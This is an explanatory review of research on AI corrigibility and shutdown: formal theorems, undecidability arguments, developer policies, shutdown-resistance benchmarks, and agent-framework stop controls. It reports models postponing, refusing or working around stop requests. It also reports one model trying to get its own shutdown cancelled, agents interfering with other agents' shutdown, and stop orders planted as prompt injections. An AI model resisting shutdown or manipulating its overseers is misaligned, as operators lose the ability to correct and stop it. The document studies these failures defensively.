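An assistant can be perfectly corrigible and still make people worse off. In Nayebi's example, an action is worth −2 to a human, shutdown is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The assistant asks to take the action, she approves, and she gets −2 instead of the −1 from shutdown. An assistant can also benefit her without being corrigible, for example by disabling its off switch and then doing something useful.

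Nayebi connects the two by borrowing the conditions of vigilance and caution from Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown instructability. If the human is vigilant and shutdown does no harm on average, the expected task payoff is at least zero. A company that deploys such an assistant can therefore claim that the assistant defers to anyone, but can claim a benefit only for users who pay attention.

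### Many rounds and learned scores

Theorem 3 extends the game to T rounds and allows for errors. Each round counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is below 1. The assumptions are now stronger:

- In every round and after every possible history, the learned total is within a fixed error of the true total.
- The assistant's plan is within a second fixed error of the best possible plan.
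- Any agent that the assistant launches inherits the same five objectives exactly.
- Each weight gap leaves a margin greater than anything that later rounds could take away.
- For the claim about benefit, the human is vigilant and shutdown does no harm on average.

A failure is any round in which the assistant acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or takes an action with avoidable impact. The theorem limits the probability of a failure anywhere in the T rounds to at most

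ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)).

Here ε combines the two errors, and C shrinks as the margins widen. If both errors are zero, the bound is zero and the assistant never fails.

If there is any error, the bound grows very quickly with the number of rounds. For γ = 0.05, the sum in brackets is 168,421 after five rounds and about 539 billion after ten. For a useful guarantee over ten rounds, the designer would have to make ε × C less than one part in 539 billion.

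A higher γ would slow this growth, but the margins do not allow it. The margin for the low-impact objective can be at most w₄. To allow for later rounds, the proof uses an upper limit on the size of one round's total, whether positive or negative, which is w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + B × w₅. This limit is more than 4w₄, because the three weights above w₄ are all larger than it. The condition on later rounds therefore requires

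2γ/(1 − γ) × 4 < 1,

which means that γ must be below 1/9. The July appendix gives a looser limit of at most 1/3, because it raises the fourth weight without counting the effect on the three above it. For higher values of γ, it suggests clipping the rewards. But clipping every round to the same range cannot help once γ reaches 1/2, since it shrinks what the assistant can gain now along with what it can lose later. The proof as it stands therefore covers assistants that care very little about the next round. Thornley's theorems suggest that patient agents are the ones to worry about.

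The claim about benefit is weaker still. Let g be the lowest expected task payoff in any round without a failure. The theorem permits an error proportional to g − B, which is zero if g equals B and negative otherwise, because B is the highest possible payoff. This happens because the proof allows for an assistant that earns B in every round while switched off. If being off were always worth 0, a similar argument would appear to give a usable condition.

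Nayebi also tracks a "control meter", a number from 0 to 1 that represents how much oversight people have lost. If no failure occurs, the probability that the meter ever rises above λ in T rounds is at most e^(−λ²/(2T)). For λ = 0.5 and ten rounds, this bound is 98.8%, so it rules out almost nothing.

The abstracts refer to objectives learned to a given mean-squared error, which is an average over cases, but Theorem 3 requires a limit on the error in every case. A score that is wrong by 1 in one case out of 10,000 has a mean-squared error of 0.0001, but its worst error is 1. An agent that searches for high-scoring plans may well find that case.

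### From "implementable framework" to "formal solution"

The July 2025 abstract introduces the "first implementable framework for corrigibility". It ends by describing the remaining work as the ordinary machine-learning problems of data coverage and generalisation, and it promises clearer guidance for today's language-model assistants. The November abstract drops that ending and claims the "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game".

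The body of the paper changed in the same direction. The July version lists ways to compute each score with current language models, such as the probability of a stop token for deference and tests of factual accuracy for truthfulness. The published version says the results "do not constitute a turn-key solution for current LLMs" and recommends the framework as a guide to what developers should try to estimate.

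The three theorems are the same in both versions, but Nayebi has changed his account of what they achieve. He now claims to have solved a problem about a game, and he leaves how to learn the five objectives in practice to later work. He concedes nothing about the mathematics, but "complete" is a strong word for a multi-round theorem with such narrow conditions. A developer can cite Theorem 1 to show that these five objectives, with these weights, do not conflict with deference. To claim that a trained model is corrigible, the developer would also need evidence that the model has the objectives and scores them accurately enough.

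### Why no program can check every program

Nayebi's theorems assume that the assistant still has the objectives its designer gave it. If an intruder has replaced them, somebody has to work out what the altered program will do. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that some questions about programs are undecidable, meaning that no single checking program can answer them correctly in every case.

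The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Suppose a checker could always determine this correctly. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of the result, running forever if the result is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The checker would therefore be wrong about that program.

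Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, used the halting problem to show that harm is undecidable too. Their argument is a reduction, which shows that a solution to one problem would also solve another:

1. Suppose a program called Harm can take any program and input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running them will harm people.
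2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation and then carries out a harmful procedure.
3. T cannot hurt anyone while it is isolated. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops, and otherwise never reaches the harmful procedure.
4. Harm's answer about HaltHarm is therefore also the answer to whether T stops.
5. This would work for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

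For example, let T check each even number from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Since the eighteenth century, mathematicians have neither found such a number nor proved that none exists. To decide whether HaltHarm is dangerous with this T, Harm would have to determine whether such a number exists.

To apply the result to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program on any input, and that at least one of its possible operations harms people. They conclude that containment is incomputable, where containment means a control strategy that stops the machine from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and otherwise lets it act.

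The result depends on the second half of that definition. A controller that blocks everything does no harm, but it fails the definition because it also blocks harmless programs. A controller that spends an hour searching for a proof of safety and blocks any program for which it finds none also fails the definition. It can still be perfectly safe if its proofs are sound and its model of the world is right. The theorem implies only that it will sometimes block a harmless program.

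Nayebi's result has almost the same proof. He asks whether an agent in a given environment has any chance of ever violating his multi-round definition of corrigibility. For any program P, he constructs an agent that simulates P, does nothing else while P runs, and commits a violation if P stops. A checker that was right about all such agents would solve the halting problem.

The difficulty is confirming that a violation will never happen. An auditor with an exact simulation can run an agent step by step and will eventually see any violation that occurs. But after a million steps without one, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent is safe or has not misbehaved yet. Nayebi extends the result to checkers that get help from protocols such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge. The question stays undecidable if the agents under inspection can consult the same source of help.

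### Checking a limited number of steps

The question is much easier if the auditor asks only about the next H steps. If the agent and its environment are both deterministic, the auditor can answer it by running them for H steps. Nayebi calls such limited questions a "decidable island" and claims that an efficient randomised test can answer them even when the agent or environment involves randomness.

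His proposition defines an agent as safe if its probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero. The test in the July appendix checks a weaker condition. It runs the agent many times and adds random noise to each result for privacy, and the agent passes if the average violation rate is below 1/4. An agent that violates corrigibility in one run out of ten would usually pass.

Repeated runs can support a more modest claim. If an agent completes 3,000 independent runs without a violation, an auditor can be 95% confident that it would commit a violation in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 runs of the same length under the same conditions. An agent that waits until step H + 1 to commit a violation would pass every time, which is one reason Nayebi advises repeating the audits.

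Nayebi adds that the audit can keep the model's weights and its users' data private because it reveals only whether the agent is safe. But in his proof, the developer sends the auditor nothing and the auditor runs the test alone. The auditor must therefore already be able to run the agent, so a developer who wants to keep the weights secret would need some further arrangement.

### Predicting an agent and switching it off

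Both undecidability results concern a checker that must predict a program's whole future before deciding whether to let it run. They do not show that people cannot switch off a particular machine. An operator watching HaltHarm search through the even numbers can cut the power after a minute without knowing whether the search would ever have ended, and the harmful procedure never runs. An off switch works without such a prediction, as long as someone presses it in time and the machine stops when they do.

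In 1960 Wiener raised the serious question of whether the operator would act in time. A machine may do its damage before anyone notices, or it may have already copied itself to other computers. These problems depend on speed, access and hardware, and would remain even if somebody found a perfect checker.

The results also concern checkers that must work for every program. It may still be possible to prove that one particular program is safe, and a designer can choose a program that makes the proof easy. For example, a designer can make an agent stop after 1,000 steps unless a person renews its permission. Whether the agent can run longer without permission then depends only on a counter, which is simple to check. Similarly, a designer can prove things about a short program that filters an agent's commands without predicting what the agent will send.

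Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricted programs and rejected them. They accept that formal verification works for narrow applications such as train scheduling, but argue that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a general-purpose programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. This is a reasonable objection to verifying everything such a machine might do, but a weaker one to verifying the switch, because a very complicated machine can still draw its power through a simple breaker.

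A real computer also has finite memory, so the halting problem for a closed computer is decidable in principle. The computer must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. In practice this helps little, because a memory of 300 bits has about 10⁹⁰ possible states. Alfonseca and colleagues cite a machine with six internal states that takes more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps to stop. Predicting what a program will do by running it to the end can therefore be infeasible even when the theorem does not apply, but cutting its power takes the same effort however long it would have run.

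## 2017 to 2026: Training models to accept shutdown, and testing whether they do

A designer wrote the five objectives of Nayebi's assistant, but the developers of large language models do not write objectives into the code. They train a model on examples and ratings of behaviour until it responds as they want, and then have to find out what it has learned. An informal argument from 2017 gives some reason to hope that training would be enough even if it succeeded only roughly. Most of the evidence on whether the training has worked comes from tests in 2025 and 2026.

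### The case for rough corrigibility

In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, said he wanted AI systems that would help him find out whether he had built the right system, keep him informed about what it was doing and leave him in control of it. He argued that an agent that cares about this even roughly should help its developers fix its remaining flaws, because it understands that they would want to know about them. He therefore described corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction, meaning that an agent that starts out roughly corrigible can be expected to become more so as its developers correct it. An agent with slightly wrong values would not help in this way, because it has a reason to protect those values.

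The argument requires retraining to remove faults faster than it adds them. Suppose an assistant starts with 100 faults, and each round of retraining removes the faults it reports but accidentally adds five new ones. If it reports half of its faults each time, it has 55 after one round and about 33 after two, and the number settles at 10. If it reports only one fault in twenty, each round removes five and adds five, so the assistant stays at 100. The kind of fault therefore matters too. Developers will soon hear about a habit of misreading dates, but a fault in what the assistant considers worth reporting keeps it from reporting that fault and others. Christiano's essay does not prove that training will produce an assistant inside the basin.

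Max Harms, a MIRI researcher working independently, took the idea further in *0. CAST* (2024; short for "corrigibility as singular target"). Harms, who names Christiano among his influences, proposes training an agent whose only goal is to be corrigible. In *AI Corrigibility Debate* he describes such agents as working robustly "to keep their human principal driving the situation", where the principal is the person the agent acts for. He thinks obedience, openness, caution and willingness to be shut down all follow from this one goal, so developers need not train them as separate rules.

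Harms gives the agent only one goal to avoid the problem seen earlier, where an agent disabled its button to protect a task worth 10. Harms's agent places no separate value on the task. It works on the task because its principal wants it done, so a request to stop removes its reason to continue. Nayebi's design, by contrast, keeps the task as the lowest of five objectives.

*Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal*, a commentary on the proposal, says such an agent would keep records of its reasoning, alert its user to problems and shut itself down when ordered, using common sense about how quickly the user wants this to happen. A robot carrying a heavy crate would presumably put it down first. Soares and colleagues had left open what an agent should do when told to stop halfway through a building job, and Harms leaves this to the agent's judgement. That is sensible with a crate, but it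 also allows the agent to decide to finish the building before shutting down.

Harms also tried a formula that multiplies empowerment by low impact to measure corrigibility. An agent that does nothing therefore scores zero however small its impact, and an agent that gives its principal great power by drastically changing the world scores little. He considered the formula close to what he meant, but not exact. He has since revised his view of what such an agent would do if its principal died. That case is awkward for any agent with this single aim, because no one is left to keep in control and the agent has no other goal by which to decide whether to stop, wait or look for a new principal.

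Harms told Wiblin in an October 2025 interview that essentially no empirical work had followed: no benchmarks, no training runs and no papers testing the idea.

He expects existing methods to produce fairly corrigible behaviour, at least in familiar settings. The main objection to relying on training concerns unfamiliar settings. Training may fail to separate two goals, as it did with the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun. A model that stops on request in ten thousand training conversations may have learned to accept correction, or only to stop when it loses little by stopping. The difference would show only when a request came late in a long job or in a form not used in training. Christiano's basin is of limited help here, because developers correct the mistakes they see, and the first serious mistake in a new setting might be a refusal to be corrected.

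### What developers ask of their models

Two large developers have published what they want their models to do about shutdown. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The company asks Claude not to undermine its legitimate overseers' ability to adjust, correct, retrain or shut down their AI systems. Claude may voice disagreement and decline to help with work it considers seriously wrong. But it may not resist through deception, sabotage or an attempt to copy itself beyond its overseers' control, and it should not collude with other AI systems that do so. For now, Anthropic ranks this kind of safety above Claude's broader ethical judgement, because training may have given Claude mistaken values that neither Claude nor anyone else has noticed.

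Anthropic also says that this priority should not depend on Claude doubting its own judgement. It wants a model that would accept shutdown even when it was sure that the overseers were wrong, which the robot in the off-switch game would not do. Anthropic's aim is closer to Nayebi's first objective.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, forbids them from adopting aims such as self-preservation or evading shutdown as ends in themselves. That wording does not cover an agent that avoids shutdown only as a means to finishing its job, but other rules do. A model must follow the instructions of the people with authority over it, so a later order to stop replaces an earlier order to work. For long tasks, OpenAI asks the model to act within a scope agreed with the user, and the scope must include a shutdown timer, a deadline by which the model stops all work unless the user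 renews it.

Both documents state a company's aims. Readers can hold the company to those aims, but the documents are no better evidence that a particular model accepts shutdown than the model's own statement that it does.

### A series of maths problems

In his review of the evidence, Thorstad considered an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance so far. In the experiment, asking for the next maths problem would trigger a shutdown, and a model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Three of the thirteen models, all from 2025, resisted in 88% to 95% of cases before any instruction to comply.

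Such an instruction nearly ended the resistance in o3 and GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Schlatter and colleagues then told Grok 4 to let the shutdown happen even if it interfered with the task, and it still resisted 67% of the time. The rate fell to 2% only when they wrote that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examined whether models resisted shutdown because of something like a survival drive or because they were confused. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to let themselves be shut down, and they could not do both. The researchers strengthened the shutdown request and told three leading models to comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. Resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when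 they explained that the operators were going to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable system, which would have given a model that wanted to survive strong reason to resist. Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not rule out self-preservation, but conclude that the behaviour has too many other possible causes in this setting to provide compelling evidence for it.

The remedy for a model that fails to stop when ordered depends on the cause, though an operator may not much care about the cause while the model is still running. If the model misunderstood because the order was ambiguous, a developer can remove much of the ambiguity by deciding in advance what a stop request looks like and what counts as obeying it.

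Thorstad cautions that the task was harmless, that this was a single study of a single task, that the problem lay largely with one model out of thirteen, and that clearer requests made it go away. He is mainly arguing, correctly, against using the experiment as evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe. His point about one model is weaker for everyday use. It is true of the runs that included an instruction to comply, but without that instruction the three most capable models resisted nearly every time, and a company deploying an agent may not think to add it.

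### ShutdownMod

A broader test became available in October 2026. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, describe a method for turning almost any recording of an agent at work into a shutdown test. Elliott Thornley, who proved the three theorems about shutdown, is one of the group. A trial goes as follows:

1. Take a recording of an agent working on a task, including its messages and the results that came back from its tools.
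2. Cut the recording at some point and give everything before the cut to the model under test, as if it were the model's own work so far.
3. Insert a request to stop.
4. Record the reply. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask for a check that the request is genuine. If it tries to continue the task, the test blocks the command.

The check helps an agent tell a real order to stop from a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Developers warn agents about such attacks, so an agent that ignores a sudden order to stop may be doing what its developers taught it. Biyani and colleagues therefore sign each request digitally. A digital signature is a code made from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the message came from the key's holder and that nobody has altered it. The model learns at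 the outset how to recognise the trusted operator's key. When it asks for a check, a program outside its working environment inspects the signature and reports the result. The model may also stop without checking.

Biyani and colleagues used 50 tasks from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified consists of faults to repair in real software projects, and Terminal-Bench 2 of jobs to carry out by typing commands. SWE-chat contains recorded sessions in which developers worked with a coding agent. The requests came in six wordings: a plain "stop now", an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer, a production failure that needed the computing resources, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, and a warning that the token budget was nearly used up. With ten cuts per task for each wording and seven models, the design has

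7 × 3 × 50 × 6 × 10 = 63,000 trials.

Non-compliance in a shutdown test means any response to a genuine stop request other than stopping. In these signed trials, Biyani and colleagues scored it more narrowly, as postponing, refusing or attempting more work on the task. Replies that did none of these things and did not register a stop either, such as empty or badly formatted ones, went into a separate category. By their scoring, non-compliance was as follows, in per cent:

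| Model (developer) | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All seven | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

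Counting every reply other than a stop raises the totals to 3.2%, 9.7% and 3.3%. The difference is large enough that anyone quoting a rate from such a test should say which replies it counts.

These figures are far below the 88% to 95% found with the maths problems, but the tests differed. Schlatter and colleagues gave models a way to interfere with an upcoming shutdown and did not tell them whether to accept it, whereas Biyani and colleagues directly asked models to stop and gave them a button to do it with. Grok 4.6 may be more willing to stop than Grok 4 was, but this comparison cannot establish that.

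Qwen illustrates why results may not carry over. Its rate was thirteen times as high on Terminal-Bench as on SWE-bench, where a developer who ran only that test would have reported 0.9%. Part of the gap may come from the test itself, because the collections differ in how the request arrives, the format of the replies and the scoring rules, as well as in the tasks.

The wording of the request also affected the rate. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench was 2.3% when the request said that the task was cancelled and 27.5% when it cited a production failure. Cancellation produced the lowest overall rate in all three collections, perhaps because it leaves the model nothing to finish. The wording with the highest rate varied by collection, and on SWE-chat it was the plain "stop now".

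In two of the collections, the rate of non-compliance depended on when in the job the request arrived. On SWE-bench, it rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last, as more models replied that they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked around the middle and then fell. Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% at the start to 2.9% at the end, largely because it stopped dismissing the requests as suspicious.

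### Why models carried on

A second AI system sorted the non-compliant replies by the reason they gave. On Terminal-Bench, 39% called the request suspicious and 22% put the task first. On SWE-bench, 14% said the work was nearly finished and more than half gave no reason. Kimi treated one budget warning as a reason to hurry and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". The stated reasons may not be the real ones, and Biyani and colleagues do not assume they are.

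Some apparent resistance was probably a mistake in choosing an action. On SWE-chat, in 18.5% of the non-compliant replies that the second system could label, the model agreed to stop and asked for no extra time, but then chose the action for postponing. The share was 46% among non-compliant replies to the plain "stop now". Qwen's 18.2% on that wording, its worst result on SWE-chat, may therefore partly reflect such mistakes. An operator would still find the agent running, but a clearer menu of actions might fix much of the problem without any change to the model.

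Other cases are harder to excuse. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant replies came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one trial on another collection, Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was authentic, then postponed it because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. This is a poor habit in a system whose operator may be stopping it because the fix is dangerous, even though most offices might accept the same delay from a human colleague.

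Models explicitly postponed or refused in only 17% of the non-compliant replies on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench. In most of the others, they kept issuing commands. A company that searched its logs for refusals would therefore miss most of the non-compliance.

### Requests without a signature

Before adding signatures, Biyani and colleagues sent the same six requests as plain text, with no trusted operator and no way to check the requests. They ran 300 trials per model on each of the two benchmarks. They also planted the overseer's emergency halt in files and query results that the agent read during Terminal-Bench tasks, 32 times per model. In those cases an agent that stops has failed, because anyone who can edit a file it reads could switch it off.

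In the unsigned trials, every reply other than a stop counted as non-compliance. The published comparison sets these rates beside the narrower ones from the signed trials, and so overstates what the signature achieved. Fable 5, for example, appears to go from 0.1% on SWE-bench with signatures to 3.7% without. Counting every reply other than a stop both times, the change is from 2.9% to 3.7%. The table uses this broader count for Terminal-Bench:

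| Model | Did not stop, signed request | Did not stop, unsigned request | Stopped on a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

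Six of the seven models stopped more reliably when the request was signed. DeepSeek did much worse with signed requests, and in most of its failures on those trials, it neither stopped nor attempted any work. The signed version requires a more exact format, which may explain some of these failures. Each signed request also included a reminder that the model could check it, so the signature may not account for all of the improvement in the other models.

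Without signatures, the models that obeyed genuine requests most readily were generally the easiest to fool with planted ones. Gemini ignored only 4% of genuine requests but obeyed 81% of planted ones, while Qwen ignored nearly half of the genuine requests and obeyed none of the planted ones. The planted requests may have been unusually persuasive, because they used the wording of the overseer's emergency halt, which models obeyed most often when it was genuine. The sample was also small, since only two of each model's 32 requests were hidden in query results.

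A signature should let a model avoid both mistakes, but Biyani and colleagues did not test planted requests with the signature check available, and every check the models completed on the benchmarks confirmed a genuine request. How models react to a forged signature is therefore still unknown. A signature also doesn't protect a model that doesn't check it. GPT-5.6-Sol checked only 7% of the signed requests on Terminal-Bench but stopped for nearly all of them, so it might stop just as readily for a forgery.

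In a smaller comparison on SWE-bench, Biyani and colleagues gave 19 models only the plain, unsigned "stop now". Fifteen models failed to stop in 10% of trials or fewer, but Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed in 44% and the small Qwen 3.5 9B in 78%. Kimi K3 failed in 4% of these trials, but in 46% of the unsigned trials with a budget warning on the same benchmark.

### What the test leaves out

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average was 0.975 for Terminal-Bench, 0.948 for SWE-bench and 0.788 for SWE-chat. The SWE-chat score was slightly below the 0.807 that the same judges gave to genuine conversations from another source. But the SWE-chat recordings had averaged only 0.430 before the shutdown request, so the request made them look more like evaluations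 to the judges. The scores also describe what the judges noticed, which may not be what the tested model noticed.

The trials begin when a shutdown request arrives, so they cannot detect a model that prevents the request. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would score as fully compliant. Thorstad describes an experiment in which a model could try this. Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock, and it tried to get the shutdown cancelled. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* reports tests from September 2026 in which Knecht, Schaller and two colleagues found that agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

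Biyani and colleagues also tested only goals that came with the task. A model that had picked up another goal in training might stop when working on an assigned task, such as a bug report, but resist when stopping would interfere with its own goal. All three collections involve software, and a reply that acknowledges a stop does not show that the underlying process has ended.

### How much a clean result proves

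Fable 5 had no scored non-compliance in 3,000 trials on Terminal-Bench. It would be wrong to conclude that its rate is zero. If a model fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, which gives the earlier figure of about 0.1% for 3,000 clean runs.

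But the 3,000 trials come from only 50 tasks, with 60 trials on each. Suppose that whether a model stops depends entirely on the task, so that it either always stops on a given task or never does. After the first trial on a task, the other 59 reveal nothing new. The test is then worth 50 independent trials, and the bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058, or about 6%.

The truth probably lies somewhere between. Statisticians describe the clustering with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if trials on the same task are no more alike than trials on different tasks, and 1 if they always agree. With 60 trials per task, 3,000 trials are worth roughly 3,000/(1 + 59ρ) independent ones:

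| ρ | Equivalent independent trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 435 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 98 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% |

Even a slight tendency to cluster makes the bound seven times as high. A test without failures also gives no way to estimate ρ, because every task has the same result. Biyani and colleagues calculate their error margins by redrawing whole tasks at random from the data, but this method fails here too. Redrawing from 50 tasks without a failure always gives zero, so the published interval for Fable 5 is 0.00% to 0.00%. They warn that such an interval does not establish zero risk.

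A tester who wants a tighter bound should therefore add tasks before adding trials. Three thousand different tasks with one trial each would support the 0.1% figure if the tester drew them at random from the work the model will do. The same reasoning applies to wording. If obedience depended only on the wording of the request, and the six wordings were a random sample of the possible ones, a model that obeyed all six could still ignore as many as 39% of all possible wordings.

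The result depends just as much on how the tester counts non-compliance. Fable 5 registered a stop in 93.9% of those 3,000 trials. In the other 6.1%, about 183 replies, it neither stopped nor did anything that the scoring treated as non-compliance. If non-compliance means any response other than stopping, all of those replies would count as non-compliant. Their practical effect depends on the program running the agent. If the program treats an unclear reply as a stop, no harm follows, but if it passes the agent the next piece of work, the agent may carry on.

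If a company expects to send 10,000 stop requests a year, a bound of 0.1% on the failure rate allows up to about 10 failures a year on average, and a bound of 5.8% allows up to about 580. If the company cannot tolerate even 10, further testing will be slow, because showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million independent trials without a failure. It would do better to add a shutdown mechanism that works even if the model does not comply.

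## 2026: Stopping an agent's actions from outside

A shutdown mechanism that works whether or not the model complies has to be part of the software around the model. A language model only produces text. To pay a refund or send an email, it writes a request, and an ordinary program called an agent framework reads the request and runs the right tool. Frameworks also let the operator require a person's approval before an action, cancel a run or set a time limit. These controls work without the model's compliance as long as the framework carries them out correctly.

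### What a stop should guarantee

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, writes down what operators expect from these controls as a contract with four clauses:

1. Approval: while a run waits for a person's decision, none of the actions under the operator's control takes effect.
2. Rejection: an action that the operator rejects never takes effect.
3. Resumption: when the run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
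4. Cancellation: once the framework has reported a cancellation or a timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

An action takes effect when the tool can no longer take it back, for instance when the tool hands an email over for delivery. Calculating a refund or asking permission to pay it does not count as taking effect. The contract therefore requires less than shutdown, because an agent may keep computing after a stop as long as nothing reaches the outside world.

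No framework maker formally promised these four things. Khan describes the problem as a mismatch between what operators are led to assume and what the software does. For example, LangGraph's documentation says its pause lets a developer "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", which most readers would take to mean that the whole run waits.

### Six frameworks that did not meet it

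Khan tested six widely used frameworks with small programs that contained no AI model, so the results depended only on the framework. None of the six met the whole contract:

| Framework | During a pause | After a rejection | On resuming | After a cancellation | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| LangGraph.js | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
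| Microsoft Agent Framework | Broken | Broken | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Broken | Broken | Kept | Broken | Kept |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Broken | Broken | Kept | Broken | Kept |
| CrewAI | No such pause | No such pause | Not tested | Broken | Reported late |

In the five frameworks with an approval pause, other actions from the same run could take effect while the operator was still deciding. If one of them was a payment, rejecting it afterwards had no effect, so both the approval and rejection clauses failed. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, the pause held back all 694 actions scheduled for later and none of the 577 already under way. CrewAI has no approval pause, because it asks for a person's opinion only after a tool has run. When a job overran its time limit, CrewAI let the action finish before reporting the timeout.

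These failures are avoidable, since some frameworks kept the clauses that others broke. Three frameworks record what a run has already finished, so resuming does not repeat it. OpenAI's does not allow a time limit on a tool that it could not interrupt. Cancellation was harder to predict. In three frameworks it worked for one kind of tool and failed for another, and an operator would have no easy way to tell which kind was running.

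Whether the approval pause fails in practice also depends on how a model arranges its work. Khan ran four models on LangGraph, 300 times each, on three tasks that tend to trigger the failure. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs (18%). This happened in 133 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model. Whenever a model arranged its work in the vulnerable way, the action took effect during the pause.

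Everyday rates are probably much lower. On a broader set of ten tasks, GPT-4o arranged its work in that way 14% of the time and Claude 4%. On a set of customer-service tasks written by other researchers, both models mostly acted one step at a time and that pattern never appeared, though GPT-4o sometimes requested two or more changes at once, which is also vulnerable. Khan also collected thirteen public bug reports. Some describe repeated actions or cancelled work that carried on, but none describes an action taking effect while somebody was deciding whether to allow it. The gap is therefore mostly latent for now. But an operator who counts on a model acting one step at a time is again relying on the model's behaviour, which may change with the next model.

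### A gate outside the framework

The pause fails because it stops only the branch of work that asked for approval. Khan argues that a framework that runs several branches at once has three options. It can make every branch wait, which loses the speed gained by running them together. It can let the other branches act, which breaks the contract. Or it can send every action to a separate checkpoint with access to the operator's decisions. The same options apply to software built to survive crashes. Temporal, an engine that records each finished step so that a job can resume after a crash, never repeated an action in the tests, but it let another branch act during a pause. Its documentation does not claim to prevent this.

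A framework's makers could build in such a checkpoint, but operators would then depend on every framework, and every new version, having one that works. Khan built it as a separate program, SoundGate, which a tool must consult before it acts. Each submission names the run, gives a key that identifies the action, and says whether the action needs approval. The gate checks in this order:

1. If the operator has cancelled the run, refuse.
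2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If the operator has rejected this action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until the operator decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

For example, an agent submits a refund for order 1042 under the key "refund-1042", and the gate holds it. If the operator rejects the refund, the gate blocks it every time the agent resubmits it. If she approves it, the gate releases it once and blocks the duplicate if the framework later repeats the step. If she cancels the run while the refund is waiting, the gate drops it and blocks everything else submitted from that run, including requests from a part of the program that didn't detect the cancellation. Meanwhile, branches that only read or calculate carry on because they have nothing to submit.

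Each refund needs its own key, and every retry must reuse it. If two different refunds share a key, the gate blocks the second, and the unpaid customer will probably complain. If a repeated step generates a new key for the same refund, the gate cannot recognise the repeat and may release the refund twice. A key built from the order number avoids this because it is the same on every attempt.

When Khan routed the actions from the same 1,200 runs through the gate, none took effect during the pause. The gate also blocked every failure found in the six frameworks. In a test on 20 customer-service jobs with automatic approval, the gate released all 20 legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each.

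### What is proved, tested and assumed

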